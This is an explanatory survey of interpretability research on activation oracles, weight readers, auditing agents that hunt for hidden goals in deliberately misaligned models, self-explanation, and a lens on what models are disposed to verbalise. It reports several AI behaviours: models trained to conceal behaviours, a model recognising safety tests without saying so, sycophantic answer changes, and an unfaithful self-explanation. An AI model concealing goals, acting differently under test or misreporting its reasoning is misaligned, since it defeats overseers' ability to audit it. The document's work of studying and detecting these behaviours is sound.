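A grading model scored the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, and the average was 2. The agent did equally well with an existing tool that needs tuning for each task, and slightly worse without any access to internals. A score of 2 means that the agent found the topic, such as finance, but did not notice that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues consider this close to the highest achievable score, because only one of the six models misbehaved significantly outside its topic. But there seems to have been room to do better, because the models still gave bad advice on their topics, and the agent could have scored 4 by naming the topic and saying that something about it was unsafe.

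### Answering from reconstructed text

As with the two random bits, a strong reader can find the right answer whether or not the network has computed it. For example, a reader who knows the small network's weights can recover the inputs, 5 and 2, from its hidden values (3, 2, 0) and pick the larger.

Language models allow the same shortcut, which Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call text inversion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Suppose a model writes "modular arithmetic", then stops and starts to correct itself. If the oracle describes the model as uncertain about modular arithmetic, it may have detected uncertainty, or it may have reconstructed the nearby words and guessed from them. In the second case, reading the text would have worked as well. The later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, traces the problem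 to the oracle's training, which consists mostly of predicting nearby tokens.

To separate the two explanations, Jakkli and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the information they gave the model. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that lacked something essential. In one pair, the complete version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only its area. They found 54 neutral phrases in the model's working, such as "That means we only need to", and forced the model to produce the same phrase while working on the incomplete problem. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

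| Problem | Phrase | Oracle said information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

When the phrases were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, whether or not the problem was complete, so it seems to have responded mainly to the words. But the vectors for a few neutral words may hardly reflect that a number was missing several sentences earlier. The test would be more conclusive if a probe could distinguish complete from incomplete problems using those vectors.

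Other tests gave similar results. The oracle gave answers like 10 and 12 when asked which number the model was about to produce, for arithmetic problems whose answers included −8,369 and 138. Jakkli and colleagues also changed an earlier step in a model's reasoning so that the model corrected itself for a different reason. The oracle's answer changed to match in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading.

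An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations it is given. Jakkli and colleagues studied Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of such a model and contained the suppressed facts. Its answers were at least as good without activations as with them.

In one successful test, Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. They suspect that this sensitivity partly explains the good results on secret words, since fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose may shift its activations in a similarly constant way. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to prevent such a shift by making ordinary conversation 90% of the training data for two of their three sets of models.

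### A better recipe

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training to discourage text inversion and make the answers less vague. Their most effective change was a new set of questions written by another language model. This model split a transcript of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that part. For example, if the first part does not mention which method the target model will try next, a question about that might qualify.

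Bauer and colleagues also gave the oracle vectors from five neighbouring layers instead of one, inserted them at twice the strength, and trained the oracle on text that the target model had written. The oracle's average chance-adjusted score on their own set of eleven tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, but the oracle became noticeably more specific and followed instructions better.

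Bauer and colleagues also dispute some of the earlier failures. Jakkli and colleagues had found that an oracle could barely detect when a model changed its answer to please the user. They measured how often the oracle ranked a random example of this behavior above a random honest answer. It scored between 0.55 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe scored 0.77, but on the same examples it was trained on. According to Bauer and colleagues, oracles of this family tend to say "no" to any question, but the probability they give to "yes" is still informative. On a similar task, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, while its probabilities scored 0.83. This explains the earlier result only if Jakkli and colleagues computed their scores from the oracle's final answers.

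The oracle also does better with more vectors. When asked why a model was about to correct itself, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last token's vector and 2.10 with the last 50. The target model scored below 2.10 when given the full text and the same question.

Bauer and colleagues still regard text inversion as the main difficulty in evaluating oracles. Early in the project, they trained a model on the same task as an oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held across all tasks, they say, an oracle would still help establish whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, but it would be no better for monitoring a model than a reader of the text. They also could not train an oracle to do significantly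 better than a linear probe on narrow tasks.

### Present in the activations, absent from the answer

An oracle's failure to report something is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) studied oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, using models with secret words like those in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. In the clearest comparison, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles with a blind spot for the word named it only 35% of the time, although they often recovered other words. The activations must have contained usable information about the word, because the ordinary oracle, which had the same design, could extract it.

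The information also reached the oracles that failed to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations to identify which of five secret words was involved. The probes were far more accurate than the 20% expected from guessing, even when the oracle ranked the right word low among its possible answers. Such probes might detect which model the activations came from rather than the word itself, a problem that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for the probes they trained on the target models. Even so, the results show that the relevant difference was still present in the oracles' activations.

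An oracle can report a concept correctly only if the concept is in the target's activations and the oracle both detects it and puts it into words. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these failed. Even a correct report doesn't show that the target model uses the concept. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. Only an intervention, like the earlier one on h1, can show that the target relies on the concept.

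### Reading weights

An oracle reads only the activations that the target model computes on a given prompt, which are occurrent states in Chalmers's terms. A disposition stored in the weights can show up in those activations, as the favourite foods did when the prompt contained the right name. But if a model behaves oddly only after a rare phrase, its activations on other prompts might contain no evidence of that behaviour. An oracle that read the weights instead would not depend on finding the right prompt.

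The simplest reader of this kind is a network that receives another network's weights and returns one number, such as an estimate of its accuracy. Researchers can train one on thousands of small networks whose accuracy they have already measured. The main obstacle is that infinitely many lists of weights give the same function, so a reader that treats every list as new has to learn the same fact many times.

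For networks with one layer of ReLU units, multiplying each unit's incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight, and keeping only the sign of the outgoing weight, removes the effect of rescaling. If the rescaled h1 has incoming weights (2, −2) and outgoing weight 0.5, the result is (1, −1) with a plus sign, the same as for the original h1. If the reader then processes every unit in the same way and adds up the results, the order of the units makes no difference either.

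| Unit | Original | First unit rescaled | One sign changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (1, −1), plus | (1, −1), plus | (1, −1), plus |
| h2 | (0, 1), plus | (0, 1), plus | (0, 1), plus |
| h3 | (0, −1), minus | (0, −1), minus | (0, −1), plus |

The first two networks now look identical to the reader, as they should. The third gives a wrong answer whenever b is negative. If b is negative in half of all pairs, a good reader would predict an accuracy of 50%. That prediction could be very useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the network, but it doesn't show which inputs cause the errors or why. An explanation would be that the network fails when b is negative because its third unit adds where it should subtract, but the reader was never trained to produce explanations.

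Other models that read weights answer in words. Karvonen and colleagues cite *Learning to interpret weight differences in language models* (2025), in which Goel and colleagues trained models to describe the effect of LoRA adapters. Such a description is an explanation by the definition used here, but it covers what an adapter does to a model's behaviour, so it could have high fidelity without being faithful to how the adapter does it. There is also much less to read in an adapter than in a whole model, since an adapter contains only the changes to an existing model. Even so, different adapters can be equivalent, because doubling every number in one of an adapter's two thin tables and halving every number in the other leaves their product unchanged.

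### AI agents with interpretability tools

Somebody has to choose what to ask oracles and probes and interpret the results, and AI agents can do this too. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that Anthropic built to check models for unwanted goals and behaviour. Anthropic reported that the agents had uncovered hidden goals in tests, and that it was using them to help audit its Claude 4 models.

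*AuditBench* (2026) tests whether particular tools help such an agent. It consists of 56 language models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two methods of instilling them and two levels of adversarial training. An investigator agent questions a model over several turns, using whatever tools it has, and then states what it thinks the hidden behaviour is. The agent and the models stay the same while the tools change, so differences in the agent's success show how much each tool contributes.

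The developers compared 13 sets of tools. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that the most effective ones used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts for the target, without examining the target's internals. Tools that read the internals could help, but mainly with easier targets.

Some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but often failed to improve the AI agent's results. Anthropic calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three possible reasons: the agent may use the tool too little, struggle to separate useful results from noise, or fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis.

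Karvonen and colleagues' agent did slightly better with a tool that read internals than without one, which seems to conflict with the AuditBench results. But their agent also had access to the model from before the fine-tuning, and the tool received the difference between the two models. An unknown change is much easier to find by comparing two models than by examining one. The two studies also used different hidden behaviours and different alternatives to white-box tools. Longer exchanges did not help Karvonen and colleagues' agent either. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools, so the AuditBench results may reflect the limits of early 2026 agents as much as those of the tools.

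### A second network to trust

A person who reads a probe's score at least knows that a fixed linear rule produced it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer. They also observed that it often guesses when it has little information, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty. The oracle is itself another network whose internals its users cannot read, and it can misread the activations or misreport what it read.

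Some ways to check an oracle's answers don't require understanding how it works. Running it without activations shows whether it could have answered from its own knowledge, and giving it activations from the same words in a different context shows whether it depends on more than the words. Bauer and colleagues also suggest asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, an oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted word.

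Agreement among an oracle's answers does not rule out an error that it makes every time. The oracle that answered 10 or 12 to one arithmetic problem after another was consistent, and Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles with blind spots were often confident in a wrong word. Testers could recognise these errors because they knew the right answers, usually having planted the secrets themselves. They would not know the right answers for a model whose hidden behaviour, if any, arose by accident.

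Handing the oracle's answers to an AI agent adds another network that can make errors. In Karvonen and colleagues' test of what fine-tuning had changed, an agent interpreted the oracle's descriptions and a grading model scored the agent's conclusions. The result therefore depended on the agent and the grading model as well as the oracle and the target.

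## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

Activation oracles usually start as copies of the models they interpret. Barez and colleagues report that this tends to work better than starting from a different model, which suggests that a network may be unusually well suited to interpreting itself. If so, an AI trying to understand another system might do best to train a copy of that system to answer questions about the original.

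Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, define the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. In Barez and colleagues' version, a model that interprets itself can access internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. This version is easier to satisfy, because it would hold even if an oracle built from an unrelated model recovered the same variables just as well. This section uses "privileged access" to mean an advantage over other models trained on the same evidence.

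The condition about evidence excludes uninteresting successes. GPT-4o can correctly say that OpenAI made it, but probably only because its training data or prompt contained that fact.

### The test

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the test that later researchers have adapted. They fine-tuned one model, M1, to predict its own behaviour, and a second model, M2, to predict M1's behaviour from the same examples. They then asked both models new questions about M1, such as what the second character of M1's answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals. Neither model could write out any reasoning first. If M1 does better than M2, even though M2 is generally more capable, M1 is probably using something besides the training examples.

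Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 30,000 examples, and its accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour. The researchers also took a model that could already predict itself and fine-tuned it to behave differently. Its predictions changed to match the new behaviour, even though the fine-tuning included no examples of predictions about it.

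They suggest self-simulation as a mechanism but did not test it. M1 may internally compute the answer it would have given, then derive the requested property from it. This requires no understanding of how M1 works. Suppose M1 handled pairs of numbers like the faulty copy of the small network, which has one wrong sign and returns 7 for (−1, −4) instead of −1. Asked whether its output for that pair would be positive, M1 could compute 7 and correctly answer yes without detecting the wrong sign. If M2 had learned from its examples that M1 returns the larger number, it would compute −1 and incorrectly answer no.

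Self-simulation would also explain why the models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, because a model would have to compose the output internally before it could answer.

### Questions about internals

To test whether the advantage extends from a model's outputs to its internals, Li and colleagues fine-tuned explainer models to answer three kinds of questions about a target model with frozen weights.

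| Question | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does a given direction in the activations respond to? | A direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" responds to city names | Automatically written labels |
| What happens if an activation from another input replaces this one? | Copying an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" might change "France" to "Italy" | Running the experiment |
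| What happens without part of the input? | The answer to a multiple-choice question might change without "Hint: B" | Running the target without the hint |

For the first two kinds, the explainer receives the relevant activation vector along with the question, much as an activation oracle does. "Self-explanation" is a slightly loose term here, because the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target.

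The training signal is the same measure of surprise that Xu and colleagues use to define usable information:

```
loss = average over questions q of  −log p(E | q),   where E = T(M, q)
```

M is the target, T is the outside method that supplies the correct answer E, and p is the probability the explainer assigns to E. Because every explainer gets the same questions, vectors and answers, the experiment compares how much usable information different models can learn to extract from them.

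Because the correct answers come from outside methods, an explainer can only learn what those methods can find. This matters little for the second and third kinds of question, where the answers record what the target did. The labels for the first kind, however, are a language model's guesses, and many are poor. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that an automated judge had scored zero, and blamed the explainer for only about 27 and the original label for about 43. In one case the label mentioned computational processes, while the explainer correctly described phrases like "rather than" that mark a contrast.

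Training on many noisy labels can apparently produce descriptions better than the labels, since the explainers scored slightly higher than the labels on one measure. But if the labelling method makes the same mistake every time, the explainer will presumably learn it too.

### The main result

The target in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues trained all the explainers on features from a sparse autoencoder, then tested them on features left out of training, on full activation vectors from ordinary text, and on the differences between activations for pairs of similar inputs.

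A judge scored the descriptions of new features by how closely they matched the labels. For the other tests, a simulator model read the explainer's description and predicted how strongly the vector would be active on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New features (judge) | New features (simulator) | Full activations | Differences |
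|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
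| Target without explanation training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On new features, the other models did fairly well. Qwen3-8B scored six points below the target with the judge, and the aligned version of the 70B model matched the target with the simulator. The gaps were large on full activations, a kind of vector that none of the explainers had trained on. What the other models had learned about features carried over poorly to these vectors, and they did worse than looking up the most similar training feature and repeating its label.

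The target without any explanation training also beat every trained outside model on full activations. Its score of 43.3 is an upper bound, because Li and colleagues inserted each vector at five different strengths and kept the best description. Still, the result suggests that the target's layers can already do much of the interpretation of its own activations, and that training mostly teaches it to express that interpretation.

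This would explain why the target needs so little data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen3-8B reached 46% of its own final score, which was much lower.

### The advantage of close relatives

Llama-3-8B has the same architecture as the target and had very similar training. It did about as well as the target in every test. Under a literal reading of the hypothesis, the target should have done better.

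The results for another target, Gemma-2-9B, fit the literal hypothesis even less well. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 at describing its own features, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5 at describing the same features. Li and colleagues think the abilities gained from instruction tuning mattered more than the slight difference between the two Gemma models. The advantage therefore seems to come from being similar to the target, and a similar model that follows instructions better can outperform the target itself.

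They also measured similarity directly, by comparing each explainer's activations with the target's on the same text. Similarity was about 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for its instruction-tuned version, 21% for the aligned 70B model and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. On the whole, the more similar models gave better descriptions.

A low figure does not necessarily mean that two models represent different things. For the inputs (5, 2), the small network has hidden values (3, 2, 0). The equivalent network with its units reordered has (0, 3, 2). The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, and here it is only:

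```
(3×0 + 2×3 + 0×2) / (√13 × √13) = 6/13 ≈ 0.46
```

An observer used to the first network would mistake the second value, 3, for b, which is 2. Putting the units back in order raises the similarity to 1 and removes the error. Similarly, Qwen3-8B could represent much of what the target does, but in different coordinates.

The alignment experiment supports this. Llama-3.1-70B's activation vectors have twice as many dimensions as the target's, so Li and colleagues needed a matrix to convert one into the other. When they started training from a random matrix, the 70B model scored 12.6 on full activations. When they first fitted the matrix to bring the target's converted activations as close as possible to the 70B model's own on the same text, it scored 33.8. The 70B model was equally capable in both cases, so much of its initial failure came from poor conversion of the target's activations.

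It is not clear why the aligned model still fell short of 49.7. A more flexible translation than one matrix per layer might close the gap, or the larger model might represent some things in ways that no translation can align. Li and colleagues did not report results for a pre-aligned version of Qwen3-8B, so its score of 21.1 might also rise with alignment. How easily an observer can read a target depends on how similar the two are as well as on the observer's capability. But a much more capable outsider with a good translation might still explain the target better than the target explains itself.

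Calling this advantage "access" is slightly misleading, since every explainer received the same vectors. Models similar to the one being explained could be better at using them.

### Predicting the results of experiments

For the other two kinds of question, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain themselves and each other. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer correctly predicted both whether the target's output would change and what it would be.

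| Target | Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model was better at explaining itself. These abilities came from the training, since the untrained Qwen3-8B was right only 5% and 9% of the time. It rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although its answer did change in about half the cases.

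These scores probably do not reflect much reading of internals. In the hint task, the explainer sees only the text of the question and the hint. Qwen3-8B can work out what it would answer without the hint by, in effect, answering the question, which is self-simulation, as in the work of Binder and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B instead has to learn which questions Qwen3-8B gets wrong and how.

The activation contributed little even in the other task. Qwen3-8B scored 64.0 when Li and colleagues trained it with the replacement vector and 59.9 when they trained it without, which is still higher than Llama-3.1-8B's score with the vector. The feature descriptions are therefore their best evidence about whether models can read internals.

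### Behaviour in ordinary conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a wider range of behaviour and found no privileged access. They used an AI agent to search a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and look for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)`, a function in a short program, as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

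Such experiments yield claims that are easy to check, for example that renaming the parameters would change how often the error occurs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about each model, then tested them on over a thousand new claims about each. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it.

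Training made each model much better at predicting its own behaviour. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model with no training on either target, did about as well from reading the same conversations. The trained models seem to have learned the sort of thing a good outside observer can infer from the text.

In a separate experiment, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave an agent based on Opus 4.8 three tools that read activations, including an activation oracle, but none improved its predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the agent scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. One tool describes activations in free text. When the edited feature caused the behaviour, the descriptions included that causal link only 0.6% of the time, though they often mentioned the feature and the behaviour separately. If activations seldom reveal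 such causes in a usable form, a model may gain little from access to its own activations, although it also has its weights.

### Explanations that help someone else predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations in ordinary prose. They gave a model a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first would answer a similar question, for instance about an older patient. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

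```
NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation adds 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, NSG ranged from 11% to about 37%.

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the same question.

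| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, other model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped more than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. But the other model's explanation still produced 88% to 95% as much improvement, so most of the benefit came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it.

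Mayne and colleagues' test doesn't establish their claim that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's input-output behaviour. The other model had not trained on the target's behaviour and shared only a single answer with it, so it seems to have been explaining its own choice, which it may have made for different reasons. A model that had learned from thousands of the target's answers might have written an equally good explanation.

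Some models may also have used reasoning they wrote before answering. The Gemma models had no such reasoning and still showed an advantage, but their advantage was the smallest of the five.

The scores are averages, and some self-explanations are badly wrong. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve in a dilemma where staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

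### How far the studies disagree

| | Li and colleagues | Karvonen, Ong and colleagues | Mayne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the explainer produces | A description of a vector, or the result of an experiment | Yes or no to a claim about behaviour | A prose explanation for another model |
| What the other model has to go on | The same training examples | The same training examples | The same question and answer |
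| Advantage of explaining oneself | Large for full activations, 7 to 25 points for experiments | None found | 1.7 to 4.3 points |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. In their privileged access test, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave neither model activation vectors to describe, so their result doesn't contradict the one about full activations. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage over outside models that hadn't been trained on the target, and that advantage could easily vanish if the outside models were trained on it.

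The real conflict is over the hint task, a narrow version of predicting what an edit to a prompt will do. Li and colleagues found that models had a clear advantage in explaining themselves on this task, while Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used essentially the same two models and found no advantage for edits in general. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues are uncertain why. They mention that the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no advantage in a hint setting with GPT-4o and a 70B Llama model. Another possibility is that more varied questions require more training, because the target and the other model may both have to learn how the target generally behaves before the target can benefit from information only it has.

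The length of the outputs may also matter. In the hint task, the target gives a single letter, which a model can compute before answering a question about it. The claims about ordinary conversations concern whole responses and how often something happens across many of them. A model can hardly simulate all of that internally, and Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction breaks down for long outputs. Length doesn't explain the null result with hints, however. Running both comparisons on claims about one-word answers would help settle whether length matters.

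Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Their evidence against it includes Song and colleagues' finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models'. Temperature controls how randomly a program picks each word from a model's scores. The program applies it after the network has computed those scores, so the network's activations reflect the setting only through the words already picked. The finding is evidence against a general ability of models to detect their own state, but only weak evidence about whether they can report what their activations contain.

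### What a model is ready to put into words

Even a model with privileged access might be able to report only some of its internals. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify which ones. They call their method the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says, now or later in the text, on average across a thousand prompts:

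```
J = average of  ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)
word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))
```

The activation being read is h. Multiplying it by J estimates its typical contribution to the final layer, and W is the model's own table for converting a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The other two functions only rescale the numbers. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation inclines the model to say.

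An input's average effect can differ from its effect in a particular case. In the small network, raising a by a small amount raises the output by the same amount if a is larger than b, and does nothing if b is larger. If each is larger in half of all pairs, the average effect is 0.5. This average correctly shows that a tends to matter, even though raising it slightly makes no difference for some pairs.

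Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its output contained only the count, but in the middle layers the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at any time, and most of the model's features can't be built from a few of these directions. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of the activations that can be built this way, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

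They compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information in the brain available for speech and deliberate thought, though the result doesn't depend on the comparison. If they are right, a model's account of itself could describe the workspace's contents accurately and still leave out most of the processing that produced its answer.

The workspace also seems to influence the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the corresponding words from the workspace largely undid the improvement. Other researchers, whom Barez and colleagues cite, have injected concepts into models' activations and found that the models can sometimes report them without being trained to.

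Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A word's presence also shows only that the model is disposed to say it, not that the model would say it if asked about its own state. In some safety tests, words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace, apparently because the model had recognised the test, but its output did not always mention this.

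Anyone with the weights can compute the lens, so the contents of the workspace are not private to the model. An outside observer can read "halfway" from the activations while the model outputs only "three". Information outside the workspace may be harder for both the model and the observer to put into words, but explainers like those of Li and colleagues are trained on vectors from anywhere in the activations. Comparing the explainers' accuracy inside and outside the workspace would show whether training can teach a model to describe parts of itself that it could not otherwise report.

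## Explanations that a machine can use and a person cannot

An accurate description of a model's internals is useless to a recipient that can't use it. The usual test of an explanation compares how well the recipient predicts or reproduces a model's behaviour with the explanation and without it. Mayne and colleagues' score for self-explanations is a test of this kind, and Weller's measure of how much one agent's information helps another is close to it. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) recommend the same measure for explanations between machines, and accept that the structure of these explanations may be too complex for people to understand.

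Predicting a behavior and reproducing it are different abilities. Suppose a language model answers every question in one sentence. A second model that receives an explanation of this behavior can predict it if it can say beforehand how long the next answer will be. It reproduces the behavior if the explanation makes it answer in one sentence too. A model could easily reproduce the behavior without being able to predict it, because following a request to be brief doesn't require knowing how many sentences it is about to write.

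### A new word and its synonyms

The best-known explanation that works on machines but apparently not on people is a single English word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found it while using a four-step method to add new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as an embedding, a list of numbers that enters the first layer.

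1. Take 700 questions and add a request to each, such as "Give me a ~new answer", where "~new" stands for the new word. Pair the questions with answers that have the desired property, such as being one sentence long, and with ordinary answers for contrast. With three samples per question, this gives 2,100 examples.
2. Train only the new word's embedding, so that the request makes the desired answers more likely. The embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "accurate", and all the model's other weights stay fixed.
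3. Ask the model what the new word means. The researchers either requested synonyms or put twelve open-ended questions to the model, whose answers a stronger model condensed into one long instruction.
4. Replace the new word with the synonym or the instruction and check whether the answers change in the same way.

Nobody trained the model to describe the new word, so it is surprising that the third step ever works. The fourth step, which Hewitt and colleagues call plug-in evaluation, guards against descriptions that the model has made up. They scored each replacement on 100 new questions by how far it moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training answers:

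```
gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)
```

| Property of the answers | New word | Long instruction | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
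| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word they had taught it, which produced one-sentence answers. Its list included "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the mean length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. "Lack" also reduced the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had not been taught the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it reliably makes models answer briefly, although people see no connection between the word and brevity.

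Gemma's own description of the new word falsely identified it as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included a pronunciation. A false description can therefore still work as an instruction.

The phrasing of the request doesn't explain the effect. In the main experiment, Gemma also produced "record" as a synonym, and requests for "a record answer" left the mean at 42.8 sentences. A more serious worry is that some of the other synonyms may reflect the word the embedding started from more than what it had come to mean. The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. "Lack" isn't close in meaning to "accurate", so this objection doesn't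 seem to apply to it.

Hewitt and colleagues used their own sense of English to judge that people would see no link. A proper comparison would ask people to write "a lack answer" and count their sentences. Some might well write less, since "lack" suggests that something is missing. The transfer to Gemini is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models come from the same company and may have been trained in similar ways, and because Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied training answers for the new words.

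One word can't reveal much about what a model has learned. The test with "lack" measured only length, so it doesn't show whether the two words have other effects in common, whether "lack" has anything to do with brevity in a phrase like "lack of money", or how either word produces its effect. Long instructions averaged 83%, against 39% for the best synonyms, which suggests that ordinary English can usually convey most of what the new words do.

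A high score on the plug-in test doesn't guarantee a good description either. The long instruction for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the new word itself. But the instruction was to reply with random words, strings of characters or incomplete sentences, whereas the training answers were meant to contain factual errors or other fatal flaws. It could still score well because the score measured only whether the answers were wrong.

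New words may be most useful for properties that have no everyday name. Hewitt and colleagues trained one for answers that Gemini scores as more probable than a reference answer, and others for short answers and for answers with more numbers. When asked for the first property alone, Gemma produced it 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. A person could read many such answers without working out what they have in common.

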